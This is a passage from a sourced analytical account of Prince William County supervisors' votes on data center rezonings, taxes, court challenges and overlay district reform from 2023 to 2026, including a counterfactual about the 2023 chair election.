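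The Republicans also attacked how the county had handled the case. Lawson said there was no master plan, "just a big box drawn on a map". The revised application had not gone back to the Planning Commission, and Weir's motion to send it there failed. The approval also added the land to the overlay district, which Weir called an attempt to get around the county's ordinance, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors approve data center project near Bristow*. Lawson asked why other applicants outside the district had needed special use permits or changes to the zoning text and this one did not, but the Democrats did not answer.

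Just before 5 a.m. they approved the rezoning 5–3 without explaining their votes. Wheeler would say only, "Obviously, I felt it should be approved," when the Prince William Times (2023) asked afterward. WTOP's account names four Democrats in favor, omitting Bailey, but the Prince William Times and Fox 5 DC's *Prince William County leaders vote to approve controversial Devlin Technology Park* reported five. NBC Washington corrected its tally to 5–3. The Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Res. No. 23-584* (2023), from the same session, confirms that Bailey was at the meeting, listing her among eight votes in favor of an unrelated zoning measure.

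Boddye later explained his support in Occoquan District's *Why I Supported the Devlin Tech Park Rezoning*. He wrote that data centers already surrounded much of the site, so the Board could either let new houses be built among them or allow more data centers with open space as a buffer. He blamed earlier boards for leaving only those options. In *Devlin Technology Park & The (Not-So) Silent War on Housing*, Boddye wrote that Lawson had opposed Stone Haven, a town center with 1,650 homes planned for the area, and that the county had then turned most of the land over to data centers piece by piece. He said he had cast the only vote against one of those rezonings in 2021.

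His account of the history is partisan, but it fits Lawson's admission that she used to vote for data centers. It is less convincing as a reason to approve Devlin. Residents answered that one bad rezoning did not justify another, and by Boddye's reasoning each new data center would make the next harder to refuse.

### The advice on the Digital Gateway

The Planning Commission took up the Digital Gateway rezonings on November 8, the day after the election. It recommended denial the next day, after more than 20 hours of discussion and public comment. The planning staff also recommended denial.

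The staff's main complaint was that QTS and Compass had not shown what the buildings would look like or where the buildings, power lines and other electrical equipment would go, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors approve PW Digital Gateway*. Much of the argument was over proffers, which are promises that a developer makes in return for a rezoning and that the county can enforce. Staff said that without layouts they would struggle to hold the companies to any design. They also thought the project would harm the environment and historic sites and did not comply with the comprehensive plan, even though the Board had amended the plan in 2022 to make room for it.

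The companies replied that they would be building for two decades and needed to adapt to their clients and to changing technology. Their answer on power lines was good, since utilities would not place the lines until after approval and staff conceded that the law did not require the lines' locations. But the utilities' timing does not explain the missing building layouts, which the companies could have drawn.

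The Planning Commission had considered an earlier version of the applications, and its file includes proffers dated August 25 for the southern QTS site. The developers resubmitted in November, so the Commission's advice did not cover the final applications. Staff reviewed the new versions, issued thousands of pages of analysis on December 7, and still recommended denial. On December 11, the day before the Board met, QTS's lawyer sent planners a 21-page summary of the commitments for its two sites (Calabrese, 2023, *Executive Summary of Proffers and Other Application Information*).

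The developers said they had deadlines to meet. They also had a political reason to hurry, since Wheeler would leave office in less than three weeks. Planning staff told the Board that county agencies had put the project ahead of other work, although the planning office was short-staffed and had been behind for much of the year.

### The meeting of December 12–13

The three rezonings were the only cases on the Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Agenda* (2023). The meeting began at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, December 12, and ended after 1 p.m. on Wednesday. Opponents had threatened to sue over the newspaper notices for the hearing, and the Republicans tried to postpone it, but no Democrat joined them. Many supporters came this time, and about 150 people spoke for the project and 110 against, according to Bristow Beat.

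Wheeler described a $40 billion investment and said some of the tax revenue would arrive within two years. She argued that if Prince William refused, the companies would build elsewhere in Virginia, and county residents could still face new power lines and higher electric bills. Angry again argued for a larger commercial tax base and thought the remote location suited the industry. Bailey praised the plans to preserve African American and Native American history on the site.

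Wheeler's argument about electricity has some merit, because the county shares a regional grid with the places that would have taken the project instead. But it does not apply to the objections about the battlefield, which depend on where the buildings go. The tax argument also did not address Weir's complaint that the Board's job was to check applications against the zoning ordinance and the comprehensive plan. Wheeler dismissed the opposition as about 100 "obsessive" people, but Weir said thousands had written to him against the project, compared with hundreds in his district who favored it.

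After the public had spoken, the developers offered more changes to their proffers. Weir said he had neither the time nor the energy to study them after a night without sleep, and a planning official said much the same. Weir moved to send the applications back to the Planning Commission. Boddye, who was troubled by the lack of enforceable proffers, voted with the three Republicans, and the motion failed on a 4–4 tie. (WTOP described the tied motion as one to deny the rezonings. Bristow Beat's version is probably right, because it follows the motions in order and has Angry replacing the motion to deny before the Board could vote on it.)

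Angry moved to approve all three rezonings. Boddye proposed approving only two, leaving out the southern site closest to the battlefield, but nobody seconded him. He then asked QTS to build less there, and the company agreed to lower the floor area ratio (floor space divided by land area) from 0.32 to 0.25. The rezonings passed 4–3, with Wheeler, Angry, Bailey and Franklin in favor, Lawson, Vega and Weir opposed, and Boddye abstaining.

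Franklin's district is Woodbridge and Bailey's is Potomac, as the Prince William Times (2023) and Prince William County's *Potomac District Supervisor* page confirm. Bristow Beat's report swaps the two districts.

### If Jefferson had held the chair

If Jefferson had been in Wheeler's seat and voted no, and everyone else had voted as they did, the rezonings would have failed 3–4. Angry, Bailey and Franklin would have voted in favor, and Lawson, Vega, Weir and Jefferson against.

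The assumption about Jefferson is reasonable, since on the morning of December 12 she joined Danica Roem and Josh Thomas, two other Democrats who had just won state legislative seats, in urging the Board to reject the project.

The Prince William Times, as quoted in *Supervisor Kenny Boddye's abstention was key to the PW Digital Gateway's approval* (Kiser, 2023), called Boddye's abstention critical to the approval. On the old Board it was, because a no from him would have produced a losing 4–4 tie. With Jefferson in the chair, Boddye's vote would not have mattered, because even a yes would have brought the supporters only to 4–4.

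A vote in January would have depended more on Gordy, who was replacing Lawson in Brentsville. If he had voted yes and Boddye had abstained, the rezonings would have passed 4–3. That seems unlikely, because Gordy had campaigned against "unrestrained industrial development", according to Potomac Local News (2023), and had spoken at the residents' rally against Devlin.

The weakest assumption is that the companies would have brought the same applications to a Board they expected to refuse them. They could have waited, or offered more, as QTS did when Boddye pressed it. Jefferson had never opposed all data centers, and a smaller project farther from the battlefield might have won over one of the four opponents.

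The same substitution would have turned the 5–3 Devlin approval into a 4–4 tie, and the rezoning would have failed. Jefferson had campaigned against that project too. She came to the building on the night of the hearing but did not speak, which disappointed some residents.

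## How the new Board handled data centers, 2024 to 2026

The Board that took office in January 2024 was split four to four on large data center projects. Jefferson, Gordy, Vega and Weir had campaigned or voted against them. Angry, Bailey and Franklin had voted for the Digital Gateway, and Boddye had voted for the Devlin Technology Park. Because a motion fails on a tie, Jefferson's side could block a new project, but it needed a fifth vote to repeal an earlier approval or change the zoning ordinance.

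The table lists the Board's main votes on data centers through the fall of 2026.

| Date | Question | Size | Result | Jefferson's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abolish the overlay district | Whole district | Rejected, 6–2 | No |
| September 17, 2024 | STACK rezoning, Wellington Road | 3.28 acres, with new conditions on 37.4 acres | Approved, 6–1 | Yes |
| September 9, 2025 | Bristow Campus rezoning | 58 acres, about 540,000 square feet | Rejected | Unknown |
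| October 28, 2025 | Innovation on the Parkway | Taller, denser rebuilding of one site | Approved, 5–2 | No |
| April 14, 2026 | Stop defending the Digital Gateway rezonings | About 22 million square feet | Approved, 8–0 | Yes |
| July 7, 2026 | Dulles South plan amendment | About 1,940 acres, 43 million square feet | Rejected, 8–0 | No |
| September 22, 2026 | Shrink the overlay district | Whole district | Approved unanimously | Yes |
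| September 22, 2026 | Vint Hill substation | One substation | Rejected unanimously | No |

### Rezonings in 2024 and 2025

Jefferson voted for at least one data center project. In September 2024 STACK Infrastructure, a data center developer, asked to rezone three parcels of farmland on Wellington Road. "I am so done with data centers," Jefferson said, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors approve data center rezoning*, but she added that she would "begrudgingly" vote yes because there was no good reason to refuse. Only Weir voted no, and Bailey was absent. The company promised a trail about the site's African American history, which included a horse show that began in 1903, when segregation kept Black residents out of white shows. Joann Gaskins, whose family had owned the grounds, told the Board that county officials kept lying to her about such plans.

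A year later the Board refused to rezone 58 acres along Nokesville Road for the Bristow Campus, two data centers proposed outside the overlay district. Potomac Local News' *No Data Centers to Be Found* did not give the vote count. At the same meeting, the supervisors unanimously approved a business park meant for small firms. Gordy said data centers were making land too expensive for small businesses, and Boddye agreed that the county had to make room for other kinds of business.

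In October 2025 the Board voted 5–2, with Jefferson and Vega opposed, to approve Innovation on the Parkway, a plan to replace a telecommunications and data center building near George Mason University with a taller, denser development. Supporters argued that the owner could otherwise rebuild by right without promising the county anything on design, planting or generator noise. The tally comes from Citizen Portal's *Board approves revised proffers for Innovation on the Parkway data center* (2025), a machine-written summary that gets Jefferson's first name wrong, so the tally needs checking against the minutes.

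### Taxes

The Board acted faster on taxes than on land use. Data centers pay nearly all of the county's tax on computer equipment, which is charged per $100 of assessed value. The rates and revenues below are from Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2025). Revenue includes real estate taxes and fees.

| Tax year | Computer equipment rate | Total data center revenue |
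|---|---|---|
| 2019, before Wheeler | $1.25 | $53.2 million |
| 2020 | $1.35 | $65.4 million |
| 2021 | $1.50 | $85.9 million |
| 2022 | $1.65 | $110.8 million |
| 2023, Wheeler's last year | $2.15 | $166.4 million |
| 2024 | $3.70 | $293.7 million |
| 2025 | $4.15 | $465.9 million |
| 2026 | $4.50 | Not yet known |

The new Board raised the tax rate on computer equipment by $1.55 in its first year, compared with 90 cents over four years under Wheeler's Board. This brought it to $3.70, the rate businesses already paid on furniture and other equipment. The 2025 rate matched what Loudoun had charged when Jefferson was campaigning.

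The tax rate increases explain only part of the growth in revenue. At the 2023 rate, the equipment taxed in 2025 would have brought in about $113 million instead of $218.1 million. The $105 million difference is a little over a third of the growth in total revenue since 2023. New buildings, more equipment and higher property values account for the rest. This estimate assumes that companies would have installed the same equipment at the lower rate, and there is little sign that higher taxes deterred them. The depreciated value of the equipment they reported rose from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $5.9 billion in 2025.

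Jefferson deserves some credit for the higher rates, but the Republicans had wanted them too, so Lawson would probably have raised them if she had won in November. Wheeler, who had been slow to accept the 2023 increase, might not have raised them as much.

By the end of 2025 the county had 55 completed data centers and 17 more under construction. It rezoned only about 44 acres for data centers that year, so most of the construction was probably on land where earlier boards had allowed it.

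Data center revenue made the county more dependent on an industry that Jefferson distrusted. At the end of 2025 she told Bonk (2025), in *Prince William Co. Supervisors chair breaks down 2025 successes*, that data centers had "a huge opportunity cost" and might be a bubble. In the same interview she celebrated the first cut in the county's car tax in 35 years, which data center revenue probably made easier to afford. She also asked what the county would do with the buildings when companies no longer needed them. In June 2026 she directed staff to work on a policy for decommissioning them, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework* (2026).

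### New supervisors in Gainesville and Woodbridge

Special elections changed two of the eight seats. George Stewart, a Democrat, succeeded Weir in Gainesville in 2025. Jeannie LaCroix, the Republican who had lost to Franklin in 2023, took the Woodbridge seat in 2026.

The Gainesville seat changed parties, but its supervisor still opposed data centers, and Stewart went on to lead the opposition to Dulles South. Federal job cuts, which were affecting the county, may also have helped a Democrat there in 2025. Jefferson told Bonk that about 12% of the county's workers had federal jobs.

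The Woodbridge result could have mattered more to the Board's decisions, because it gave data center opponents a likely fifth vote. Franklin had voted for the Digital Gateway, while LaCroix had spoken in favor of the 2023 moratorium on land-use hearings. But LaCroix's win is weak evidence that Woodbridge voters had turned against data centers. She had made the same case in 2023 and lost badly, and special elections often depend on who turns out.

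### The end of the Digital Gateway

Opponents of the Digital Gateway sued the county in January 2024, weeks after the old Board approved the rezonings. Twelve Gainesville residents, known collectively as the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, brought one of the two main cases, and the American Battlefield Trust led the other. Jefferson's Board therefore inherited the defense of rezonings that she had urged the old Board to reject.

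The plaintiffs argued that the county had failed to advertise the proposal properly or make its text available to the public. In August 2025, Circuit Court Judge Kimberly Irving ruled for the residents and voided the rezonings (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*). The county and the developers appealed.

On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her decision. Judge Stuart Raphael wrote that a county must follow both the state's notice law and any further advertising rules it has set for itself, so long as the two do not conflict. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), the court held the rezonings "void ab initio", meaning they had never legally taken effect. Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), published by the law firm, treats the ruling as a warning that mistakes over notice,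 timing and documents can undo even a very large project.

The old Board had heard the complaint about the notices before its Democrats refused to postpone the December 2023 hearing. A postponement might have let the county correct the notices, but it could also have pushed the vote past the end of Wheeler's term. So the elections probably contributed to the project's failure in court by giving its supporters a reason to hurry.

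The new Board kept defending the rezonings in court for more than two years. The county had spent over $1.6 million by the time of the appeals ruling, according to the American Battlefield Trust. No public tally of a vote to continue is known, so it is unclear which supervisors wanted to continue and whether Jefferson tried to end the defense earlier. Even if all four opponents had wanted to withdraw in 2024, their motion would have failed on a 4–4 tie.

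On April 14, 2026, after a closed session, all eight supervisors voted to stop defending the project, on which the county had by then spent $1.72 million, The Washington Times (2026) reported. LaCroix's arrival cannot explain the votes of Angry and Bailey, who had voted for the rezonings. The court's ruling two weeks earlier is a better explanation, since the county had by then lost twice and could appeal only to the state Supreme Court.

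The companies could still pursue the appeal without the county. Compass dropped its appeal later in April, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project*, but QTS continued alone until July 2. When it withdrew, QTS said it would end the project and wind it down responsibly, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). It added that the project would have brought tens of billions of dollars in investment, substantial tax revenue and thousands of jobs. QTS told Reuters, in *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026), that Virginia remained a major part of its business.

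The courts stopped the project over a mistake that a willing Board could have corrected by properly advertising a new hearing and approving the rezonings again. By 2026 the companies had little hope of that, because Jefferson, Gordy, Vega and Stewart together could block a new vote. The 2023 elections therefore mattered even though the old Board had rushed the approvals through.

The 2022 comprehensive plan amendment appears to still be in effect, because the court rulings voided only the three rezoning ordinances. If so, the county's long-range map will keep marking Pageland Lane for data centers until the Board changes it. A future developer could cite that map when asking a friendlier Board for a new rezoning.

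### Dulles South

Five days after QTS withdrew, the Board considered Dulles South, a proposed project just north of the Digital Gateway land, near the Loudoun County border. It would have put 43 million square feet of data centers on 252 parcels, nearly twice the square footage planned for the Digital Gateway. As in 2022, the developers needed a comprehensive plan amendment before they could seek a rezoning.

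At the last minute they asked for a postponement. Jefferson was ready to grant it, as she usually did, until Stewart objected. The Board voted 7–1 to go ahead, with only Angry in favor of waiting, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. About 95 people then spoke over five hours. Supporters said the project would help widen a congested road and that houses had already made the area less rural. They also regretted the tax revenue lost with the Digital Gateway. Opponents talked about air pollution and the roughly 6,000 diesel generators the campus would need.

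Stewart moved to reject the amendment. He answered calls for more study of the area by placing a 600-page binder containing the comprehensive plan in front of him. All eight supervisors voted for the motion, including Angry, who had moved to approve the Digital Gateway in both 2022 and 2023.

The vote was a sharp change from 2022, though the cases differed. Planning staff had recommended the Digital Gateway amendment but advised against Dulles South because it was outside the overlay district. That made Dulles South easier to refuse. Staff advice cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the old Board had ignored it in December 2023. The county also needed the money less. It had collected $465.9 million from data centers in 2025, more than the $400.5 million a year its deputy finance director had once expected from the finished Digital Gateway.

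The supervisors' reasons also did not rule out other projects. Vega warned against relying on one industry but wanted to keep good relations with it, and Gordy praised the Board for following the comprehensive plan. Gordy's reasoning would be harder to use against data centers on Pageland Lane, where the plan appears to favor them. Wittenberg (2026), in *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital*, called the two defeats a major victory for activists in a county that had seldom rejected data centers, but left open whether they marked a turning point.

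### The overlay district

Denying rezonings did not affect data centers that companies could build by right. Weir tried to address those in 2024 by proposing to abolish the overlay district, saying that most of its remaining land was close to schools. Gordy supported him, arguing that the district no longer had electricity to spare: "The power is consumed." The other six supervisors, including Jefferson, voted no, according to Bristow Beat's *Prince William Supervisors Vote to Keep Data Center Overlay District Intact*. Jefferson may have objected to Weir's draft rather than his aim, since he called it a starting point, but her election did not quickly end by-right building.

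Boddye revived the idea in 2025 with a directive to begin retiring the district. He complained that by-right projects bypassed the planning office, the Planning Commission and the Board, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Supervisors Eye Data Center Overlay End* (2026).

The Board formally began the change on March 3, 2026, and developers soon objected. The commercial real estate association NAIOP Northern Virginia wanted the county to protect rezonings and permits already under review, not just site plans. It also warned that state agencies could make applicants miss a fixed deadline for final approval. On May 19 the Board told staff to stop work. On June 9 it voted 7–0, with Vega absent, to start again with a new draft, which Gordy proposed and Boddye seconded.

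The June draft gave the industry much of what it had asked for, as the staff report in the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Zoning Text Amendment to the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District* (2026) acknowledged. The draft protected more kinds of pending application and let companies seek special use permits in several office, business and industrial zones, while the March version had limited new applications to one industrial zone.

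The Board adopted the change unanimously on September 22. Land that was in the overlay district the day before can stay there, and keep its by-right status, if it meets one of five conditions. Four of them depend on approvals that an owner already had on the day of the vote:

- proffers, accepted by the Board, that specify a data center
- an approved preliminary plan for one
- an approved final plan for one
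- a written ruling from a zoning official that allows one and is no longer open to appeal

The fifth condition covers applications that county staff accept for review within 90 days of the vote, including site plans, rezonings and permits for data centers, and reviews of electric substations. The drafts also required owners to have made substantial commitments to their projects or spent substantial money on them. Members of a county advisory committee asked what "substantial" would mean.

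Companies can no longer build data centers by right on other land in the old district. They now need a special use permit, which the Board can refuse. The district cannot grow again. Existing data centers and those under construction are unaffected.

Staff had worried that the June draft's wording might let land outside the district qualify, and might let an application unrelated to data centers count toward the fifth condition. The adopted ordinance, as described in Prince William County's *DPA2026-00006* (2026), closes both gaps. The Planning Commission had asked for a 120-day window, and for late applicants to keep their buildings at least 500 feet from existing homes and schools. The Board kept the window at 90 days, and the county's summary does not mention the setback.

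The change was therefore smaller than some of the coverage suggested. Owners who already had approvals kept their rights, and others had three months to file, although Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that by-right approvals had ended "countywide". The window closes on December 21, 2026, and only then will the county publish a map of the land that remains in the district.

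On the same day, the Board unanimously rejected a substation that Dominion wanted to build on Vint Hill Road. The Planning Commission had recommended denying the permit a year earlier, according to its *Planning Commission Annual Report 2025*. Dominion said the substation was essential to a reliable supply of electricity for homes, hospitals and other customers, including data centers. Decisions like this may give the Board some influence even over by-right projects, which still need electricity even though they don't need the Board's permission to build.
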